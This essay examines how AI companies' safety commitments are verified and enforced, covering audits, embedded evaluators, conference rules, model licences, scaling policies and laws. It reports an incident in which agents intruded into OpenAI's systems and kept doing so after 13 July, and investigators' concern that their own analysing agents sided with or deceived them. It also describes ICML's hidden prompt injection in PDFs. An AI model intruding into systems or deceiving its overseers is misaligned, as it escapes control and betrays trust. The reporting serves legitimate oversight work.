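In 2023 AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) turned these into a rubric and scored each company using public information. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The top six were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and each scored at least 60%.

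A low score can mean that a company did nothing or that it didn't disclose what it did. The researchers acknowledge that the companies' actions remain highly uncertain based on public information. They attribute part of this uncertainty to the commitments, which were often vague and had no monitoring mechanism. The scores are better evidence of how much companies disclose than of whether they kept their commitments.

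The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 for disclosing how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average for ten developers was 37 in 2023, according to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), and scores rose the following year. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) the average was 40.69, but the team had designed new indicators that year, so the change in the average is a poor measure of progress.

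The drop in participation may be more informative. In 2024 the index's team contacted 19 developers, and 14 supplied reports. In 2025 it contacted 23 and received seven reports, then prepared six more itself. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, so a company can evidently disclose far more than most do. But disclosing a test policy in full doesn't prove that anyone ran the tests.

A closer check requires access inside the company. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues that an independent party should assess whether a company follows its own framework. Anthropic and G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, had already committed to commissioning such reviews. The paper distinguishes compliance from adequacy, meaning whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough to control the risk. For example, a company that set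 a threshold no model could reach would pass a compliance review, even though its framework should be judged inadequate.

Anyone commissioning a compliance review has to decide who conducts it, when it takes place, which sources the reviewer can use, how much of the result becomes public, and what the company does if it fails the review. A review before release can still change the release decision, but a reviewer working a year later can examine everything the company did.

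METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show that part of this can work. Early in 2026 Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) published its opinion. In May, METR (2026) reviewed another Anthropic report, on AI that speeds up AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, but METR thought the survey's size and wording made it weak evidence about overall risk. An outside reviewer can therefore publish an unwelcome finding about a company that cooperates with it. But reviewing a company's argument is different from searching its records for something it left out.

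### Six days at OpenAI

The August investigation of the Hugging Face incident went further. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI safety. OpenAI gave them two days on its premises and then invited them back twice, for six days in total. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

In July METR had set out what a thorough investigation of this kind would need, as The Decoder reported. The team got some of it:

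| What METR wanted | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, since the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |

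OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use the main model either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. That was a sensible precaution, but it stopped the investigators from testing whether the model would behave the same way again.

The agreement covered seven questions and the period from 26 June to 13 July. It excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans to fix the problem. It also excluded the message boards that agents had been using in training since May, and the agents' continued intrusion into OpenAI's systems after 13 July. The team could explain in detail how the attack unfolded, but its findings don't show whether OpenAI had kept any promise about controlling its models.

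Without repeat visits, the team would have had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the team pointed out the limits of this selection, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board.

Six days was too short to read the material because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the team gave much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. The investigators said they could not rule out that their own agents had deliberately deceived them. Using another company's model might have reduced this risk, but OpenAI would have had to let its confidential transcripts leave its systems.

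### From pledge to contract

On 12 September Amodei promised that Anthropic would host embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that later that month both companies signed the White House accord, in which six companies agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

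The negotiations were harder than the pledges suggested. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

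On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had equipment, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named its four assessors as METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models.

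The terms differ a good deal:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records for four months | A handful of models and selected tests for six weeks |
| **Talking to staff** | Anthropic encourages employees to share information | Approved employees; OpenAI must know before substantive talks with others | Approved researchers |
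| **Publication** | No company veto, but redactions in narrow categories | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material | OpenAI may request redactions; nothing on models used only internally |

OpenAI's arrangements fall short of Altman's pledge. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that METR will examine one large training run, which OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote is narrower than METR had proposed. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a researcher told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen the assessments and that no standards for them exist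 yet.

The four assessments test models, and they are still useful. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will look for models trying to undermine their own controls, including during internal use. That could reveal far more than a test of the finished product. However, thezvi points out that none of the four checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

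### Who chooses, who pays and who can publish

In all of these arrangements, the company being examined chooses its examiner. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank can't replace an examiner it dislikes with a friendlier one.

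Wijk and colleagues knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. They write that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. Other evaluators probably face the same pressure, but few will describe it so openly.

Evaluators' financial ties to the companies they assess add to the problem. METR does not accept payment for such assessments, though it used about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI in August. Transluce is also unpaid, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic will pay directly and already runs a joint business group with, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter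 that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture does not meet. Refusing payment solves the conflict only for evaluators with other funding, and donations may not cover every company that needs checking.

Publication rights matter most to outsiders, who otherwise have to trust both the company and its evaluator. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic has three tiers of evaluators. Only those in the lowest tier need Anthropic's permission to publish. METR, so far the only evaluator in the top tier, can also say publicly that a redaction was excessive, without revealing what Anthropic removed.

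Redactions can still remove evidence that readers need. After a long investigation, METR reported that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, but the public version omitted some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes Cotra's view that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety framework. Verification ought to produce outside judgements like this, but readers have to check this one without part of the evidence.

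Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI's principles for assessors also call for time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This delay is reasonable for a security flaw that attackers could use, but there is less reason to delay reporting that a company skipped a promised test.

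Transluce's terms are most restrictive on the promises that outsiders find hardest to check. If its staff discovered that OpenAI was using a model internally after promising not to, they would give their full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But the agreement would prevent them from publishing the results because OpenAI had never released the model.

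## Enforcing a release condition

Enforcing a release condition means penalizing or stopping someone who breaks it. An evaluator who finds that a developer broke a promise usually can't punish the developer. A conference, a licensor, a company's own board or a government might enforce a condition, but they differ in what they can detect and what they can do about it.

### When keeping a promise pays

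A simple model from the economics of crime assumes that people break a promise when doing so pays. On this view, a promise holds if:

gain from breaking it < chance of detection × penalty

The numbers in the following two examples are invented. Suppose an author has promised to run safety tests before sharing an agent's code, and skipping them would save 60 hours. If the conference found out before accepting the paper, the author would lose a publication that took 600 hours. After publication, the worst consequence might be an embarrassing email exchange, which the author would give up 20 hours to avoid. Now suppose a company would earn an extra $30 million by releasing a model before finishing its promised tests, but would lose $100 million in business if customers found out.

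| Case | Gain | Chance of detection | Penalty | Expected cost | Does the promise hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author before acceptance, few checks | 60 hours | 5% | 600 hours | 30 hours | No |
| Author before acceptance, more checks | 60 hours | 20% | 600 hours | 120 hours | Yes |
| Author after publication | 60 hours | 100% | 20 hours | 20 hours | No |
| Company, few checks | $30 million | 20% | $100 million | $20 million | No |
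| Company, more checks | $30 million | 40% | $100 million | $40 million | Yes |

Better checking makes the author more likely to keep the promise only while the conference can still withhold something. After publication, the author is better off skipping the tests, even if everyone is certain to find out.

The "chance of detection" also has to include the chance that somebody acts on a detected breach. If outsiders notice half of all breaches but a regulator pursues only one in ten of those, the chance of a penalty is 5%.

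The model leaves out conscience, even though conscience is probably why most people keep most of their promises. It also assumes that people know the odds of being caught. It is still useful for comparing enforcers, because an enforcer deters few people, if any, unless it can both detect a breach and penalize it.

### What a conference can do

Conferences can impose a strong penalty, but usually only for a few months. NeurIPS reserves the right to reject the presentation of work that violates its Code of Ethics, and provides an address for reporting violations. This could extend its power beyond the acceptance decision, up to the conference. But an author who promises to vet applicants for a model may not receive the first application until after the conference.

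Conferences also can't enforce promises that authors never make. Happe and Cito, in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, examined 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that introduced agents for breaking into computer systems. In 57% of the papers, the authors acknowledged that others could misuse the work, but only 15% of the papers included a concrete measure to mitigate the danger. Authors published the code in 21 cases and withheld or restricted it for security reasons in four. Another 23 papers did not mention whether the agent was available. In 91% of the papers, the authors described precautions such as isolated test networks, but these protect the experiment and its immediate surroundings, not people whom others might later use the agent to attack.

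Most of these papers predate the 2026 rules of six security conferences, which all reserve the right to reject papers that don't meet their ethics requirements. USENIX Security now requires authors to list their mitigations or, if they offer none, the risks they left unaddressed. This should give reviewers more statements they can assess, although an author can still comply by admitting that a risk remains.

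### Why ICML could punish 497 papers

ICML showed in 2026 that a conference can enforce a rule on a large scale. It assigned each reviewer to a policy that either banned any use of language models in reviewing or allowed their use for understanding papers and polishing reviews. ICML applied the ban only to reviewers who had chosen it or said they would accept either policy.

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers caught people who broke the ban. The organisers hid an instruction in each submission's PDF that human readers couldn't see, telling language models to include two particular phrases in the review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of picking any given pair was less than one in ten billion. If a reviewer gave the PDF to a language model and pasted its answer into the review form,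 the phrases would usually appear. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the hidden instruction over 80% of the time.

The organisers found 795 reviews that broke the ban, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers. A person checked each of these reviews. Many ICML submissions have a designated author who must review other papers in return. ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because that author had broken the ban. It also removed 51 reviewers who had used a language model for more than half of their reviews.

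This worked because detecting violations took little effort and ICML had not yet decided on the papers. The reviewers had also explicitly agreed to a clear rule, which left little room to dispute its meaning. A promise to release an agent "responsibly" has none of these advantages, since the wording is vague and the release happens on the authors' own computers, often after publication.

Even so, the threat of losing a paper did not deter 506 people from saving a few hours. They may not have expected anyone to check, or may not have thought about it. The method was public knowledge for almost the whole review period, and Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that it was easy to get around, so it probably caught mainly careless reviewers. The penalty also fell on co-authors who may have known nothing about the review, which is a serious objection to using it more widely.

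A conference that wanted to enforce release conditions could copy part of this approach. It could ask authors to state each condition in a separate field and require evidence, such as a test report, for conditions due before the final version. When authors next submit a paper, it could ask whether they met the conditions that were due later. That would give the conference a new way to penalize broken promises, but only for authors who submit again.

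### How behavioural-use licences work

A behavioural-use licence lets people use an artefact but forbids listed uses, such as harassment or disinformation, and it can apply long after a conference has ended. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) proposed such licences as a way to make responsible use "legally enforceable", alongside government legislation.

The best-known licences that restrict use are the Responsible AI Licenses, or RAIL. An OpenRAIL licence allows any use that its clauses don't forbid, while a ResearchRAIL licence allows only research. BigScience, an international research collaboration, used a RAIL licence for its language model BLOOM. Meta wrote its own licence for the Llama models, with similar restrictions.

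Some of these restrictions matter for agents. The Llama 4 licence, which AboutCode reproduces, forbids users from impersonating other people without consent or presenting the model's output as human-generated. A persuasion experiment like the one on Reddit would therefore break the licence if it used Llama 4, even if an ethics board had approved it.

The terms are supposed to follow the model when someone adapts it. Google's licence for its Gemma models requires anyone who distributes a derived model to give recipients a copy of the agreement. The Llama 3.1 licence, as reproduced by CrowdStrike, requires anyone who distributes a model they built with Llama to put "Llama" at the start of its name. It also requires copies of Meta's material to include a notice of the licence.

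For example, a laboratory may release a model, a second group fine-tune it, a programmer build an agent on the result, and a company run the agent. The release terms reach the company only if each of the first three passes them on. If each does so 80% of the time, independently, the terms reach the company in about 51% of cases.

### How many models carry them

In late September 2022, 0.54% of model repositories on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, had an OpenRAIL licence, according to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023). *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) reports that about 40,000 software and model repositories used a responsible AI licence by the end of 2023. Nearly all the licences it analysed had clauses on discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law.

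McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, almost 650,000 of them licensed. Behavioural-use licences covered 12.1%, or roughly 79,000 if the percentage refers to licensed models. Ordinary open-source licences, which don't restrict use, covered 61.5%. McDuff and colleagues describe adoption of behavioural-use licences as increasing, but also cite an earlier finding that their share had passed 20% within 18 months of mid-2022. If the two figures are comparable, the number of models with these licences has grown, but more slowly than the number with ordinary ones.

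The team also ran a website that generates customised licences. In 14 months people used it to create more than 300, nearly half of them for source code. Licensing source code is useful for a university group whose agent consists of scaffolding around someone else's model, because the group can restrict its own code even though it has no rights over the weights.

### Terms that get lost

People who adapt a model often change its licence. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) ranked the licences on Hugging Face from the ones people tend to drop to the ones they tend to adopt. Seven of the first eight were Llama, Gemma or OpenRAIL licences. People therefore tend to replace restrictive terms with looser ones, even though at least some of the original licences require them to pass the terms on.

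In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the licences of models with the licences of the software projects that use them. They searched the code-sharing site GitHub for Python files that named any of 9,112 popular models, and kept the projects whose code actually ran one. They classed 35.5% of the 362,424 links between a model and a project as violations. Only 0.4% of the links from models with AI-specific licences led to a project with a licence of that kind. The usual pattern was a model with restrictions on use in a project with a permissive licence, which allows almost any use.

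The 35.5% figure depends heavily on the rules for counting a violation. Jewitt and colleagues found a rate of 3.2% when they used a compatibility table from the European Commission, and 1.1% with a table from an earlier study. They argue that the older tables miss violations because they were designed for ordinary software and do not cover restrictions on use. This is a good reason to distrust the low figures, but the high one probably includes some harmless cases. A programmer can put a permissive licence on their own code without changing the licence of a model that the code downloads. Users of that project would still get the model from Hugging Face under its original terms.

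The study also measured whether projects kept the licence terms, not whether they put models to forbidden uses. A translation tool with the wrong licence may be harmless, and a project may send spam even if its licence is correct. Jewitt and colleagues found that choosing a different licence would fix 86.4% of the conflicts between models and projects, so many programmers were probably careless or unaware of the terms.

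### Whether a court would enforce them

Even a licence that reaches every user may be unenforceable. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that copyright probably doesn't protect model weights, because they are a purely functional list of numbers that determines how a program turns inputs into outputs. A copyright licence permits what the owner could otherwise forbid. If the developer has no right to forbid copying the weights, nobody needs permission to copy them, and the conditions attached to that permission lose their force.

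The developer could try to sue for breach of contract instead, but a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Someone who accepts the terms on a download page may be bound by them, but someone who gets the file from a friend probably isn't. Some American courts also refuse to enforce a contract that forbids copying material that copyright law lets anyone copy. Henderson and Lemley think that laws against hacking and bypassing copy protection are unlikely to give the developer another way to enforce the terms.

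Their argument is about American law, and no court had settled the question when they wrote. It applies less to code than to weights, since copyright normally protects software people write. A behavioural-use licence on an agent's scaffolding therefore has a firmer legal basis than one on a model, though a skilled programmer can avoid it by writing new scaffolding.

Enforcement also depends on someone noticing the breach. McDuff and colleagues describe tools for tracking compliance with these licences as "severely lacking". Existing software can find copies of licensed code but is less able to show how people use them. Watermarks in a model's output might eventually help, but searching for violations would still be easier for large companies than for university groups.

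### Who has tried to enforce a licence

By December 2024, according to Henderson and Lemley, no model developer had sued anyone for damages or for a court order to stop them breaking its terms. Developers had only suspended accounts, even though people had broken the terms. For example, almost all licences for Stable Diffusion forbade creating sexual images of people without their consent, and many people used it to do so.

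In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of websites that used modified open models to create nonconsensual nude images. The lawsuit relied on California law rather than the developers' licences. Henderson and Lemley favour this approach because they think legislators should decide which uses of AI to ban, not companies posting terms on a website.

Developers can also threaten legal action without suing. ConductAtlas' *Llama Community License Agreement* explains that Meta can end a Llama licence for any breach and require the user to delete the material. In May 2026 Meta sent a legal notice about Llama derivatives to Heretic, an open-source project that removes models' trained refusals. AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response* reports that Heretic then took the models down from every repository it controlled. The evidence is thin because it comes from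 a single minor outlet, and because the project complied, no court had to rule on the licence. Still, the case suggests that a letter from a large company can be effective even when its legal basis is doubtful.

Hosting sites can enforce licences faster than courts. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* describes how Hugging Face removed models related to the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, citing a section of the underlying project's licence. A hosting site can see the licence on every model page, so it could automatically check for derived models that omit the original terms. However, it can't monitor how people use a model after downloading it, and removing the page doesn't delete their copies.

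California's AI Transparency Act requires some developers to enforce one kind of licence term. A company that licenses a system for generating content must require licensees to keep the system's ability to mark its output as AI-generated. If a licensee removes this ability, the company must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning about it, so enforcement still depends on the company finding out.

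### When the promiser changes the promise

A more basic weakness of a company's safety framework is that the company can rewrite it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the first such framework, began in September 2023 as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Many readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards were not ready.

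An early breach shows how little an outsider could do to enforce the policy. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after the policy's three-month deadline (Anthropic, 2026). It changed the interval between tests to six months, explaining that the shorter one led to rushed work. Both the admission and the explanation were reasonable, and the delay probably harmed nobody. But Anthropic had set the rule, judged the breach and written the new rule itself.

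Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the pledge to pause. The policy now separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations include a strong argument that a model won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely, along with the security this would require. Anthropic wrote of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

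Anthropic gave several reasons. If one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research on leading models. The tests had also been less decisive than Anthropic expected. Anthropic (2026) explained that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not prove that the risk was high. Some future safeguards might also be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that described security against the most capable governments as "currently not possible".

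Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong safety argument or no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good. Both promises depend on Anthropic's private judgement of other companies, so an outsider would struggle to show that either applied.

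Critics saw the change as a broken promise. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that some people concluded that all AI companies' safety commitments were worthless. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), METR's policy director, Chris Painter, told *TIME* that Anthropic was moving into "triage mode" because methods for managing risk were not keeping up with the models.

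Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, were critical at first but became more positive. They point out that the pledge always had an exception, which in 2023 covered only an extreme emergency. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same level of capability without equivalent protection. They think an honest statement of limits is better than a pledge that Anthropic would not have kept. Anthropic also kept its existing safeguards and added regular reports on the risks of its models, including some used only internally. They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports, and that Anthropic continues to largely evaluate its own work.

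Anthropic's reason for withdrawing its pledge is a strong argument for asking governments to bind every developer at once. It is a weaker defence of the original pledge, because competition was easy to foresee in 2023. Customers, employees and policymakers may have trusted the company partly because of a commitment that it withdrew before keeping it became burdensome.

OpenAI wrote a similar exception into its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It promises first to confirm that the risks have changed and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly. It must also judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

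The public acknowledgement is valuable because outsiders can check for it. But a competitor's release gives the company more to gain from breaking its promise, since each week of delay now loses it more customers. An exception for competition therefore weakens the commitment just when the company is most tempted to break it.

The rules for changing a framework matter as much as its contents. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and its board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's public mission. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect but can do so without advance notice. By the end of May it had revised version 3.0 three times. One revision strengthened outside checks by letting the Trust approve the reviewers of Anthropic's risk reports. Another clarified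 that Anthropic could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and in November it paused the general release of new advanced models. A company can evidently slow down without having pledged to, but nobody outside Anthropic could have required this pause.

### How a law makes a policy binding

A law can require a company to follow its own policy. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. A company can change its framework, but it must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. It also must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. The state's attorney general can sue over violations.

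New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, whatever their own policies say. Companies can sign a voluntary code of practice that describes one way to comply and includes a safety framework.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act (European Union) |
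|---|---|---|---|
| **Models covered** | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Similar to California | Presumed to pose systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations |
| **Revenue threshold for the framework** | More than $500 million a year | More than $500 million a year | None |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
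| **Start** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

The penalties differ greatly in size. A single fine of $1 million, even if certain, would not deter the hypothetical company that would gain $30 million from an early release. If the company had a turnover of $10 billion, the maximum European fine would be $300 million. With a 20% chance of detection, the expected cost would be $60 million, twice the gain. The European Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the market, which would remove much of the gain.

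Breaking the American laws can lead to fines, and a lawsuit would also attract publicity and could reveal internal documents. SB 53 makes violations easier to detect by protecting employees who report certain dangers and by requiring developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The first prominent complaint under SB 53 shows how much depends on a framework's wording. In February 2026, according to Fortune, the watchdog group the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself at that level, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI disputed the allegation,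 saying that the wording was ambiguous and that it had intended to require those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods.

Under SB 53, the attorney general could ask a court to decide what the framework required, in what would otherwise have been an argument about a company's blog posts and policies. But a legal duty to follow one's own policy also gives companies a reason to write vague or modest policies, because a company that promises little is harder to sue than one that promises a great deal and sometimes falls short.

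Companies can also separate their legal commitments from their voluntary ones. Anthropic meets its duties under these laws through its Frontier Compliance Framework, and describes the *Responsible Scaling Policy* as voluntary. California therefore might not enforce a promise that appears only in the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, though a false statement there about how Anthropic manages catastrophic risk could still break the law. Setting minimum standards, as the European Union does, reduces this problem because a company can't avoid them by editing its policy.

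### The White House accord

The accord that six AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 has no comparable penalties. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, though NDTV Profit reported that President Trump called it "morally binding".

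The accord may still have some effect. Journalists can ask each company to name its auditor, and a company that has none would be embarrassed. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against businesses that deceive consumers, so falsely claiming to have kept the promises could be riskier than openly abandoning them. But a company that left the accord would not be fined. In terms of the simple model, the accord makes some breaches easier to detect but sets no penalty for them.

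### What reaches a university group

The laws on frontier models will rarely affect a university group that builds agents. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 million hours on a chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. At $2 an hour, this would cost nearly $140 million. A group that writes scaffolding around a company's model is not the developer of that model. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 also exempted accredited universities engaged in academic research.

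The European AI Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research. It also exempts most research and testing done before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A European group should therefore get legal advice before it connects an agent to live websites as part of developing a product. Ordinary laws on hacking and data protection apply to universities too. Under these laws, courts can punish a group for the harm its agent does, but generally not for breaking a promise in a paper.

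The White House accord does not apply to universities at all. The bodies with real power over a university group are closer to it:

- **A conference** can reject the group's paper, but has little power after publication.
- **A funder** can make a condition part of a grant and withhold money that it has not yet paid.
- **The university** employs the researchers and can discipline them, and its ethics board can stop a study that involves human participants.
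- **The company whose model the group uses** can close its account if it breaks the terms. If the group uses open weights, the company has only the licence.

Two years after the paper appears, none of these bodies is likely to check whether the group is vetting every applicant for its code. To keep its promise credible for that long, the group can give someone else control over the release. For example, it could store the only shareable copy of the agent with the university's data office, with written instructions to release it only after the ethics board has received the test results. A researcher who wanted to release it sooner would then have to persuade the data office to break the rule too. This works only if the group deletes its other copies, and it is much easier to set up before the code is finished than after a dozen students have copies.
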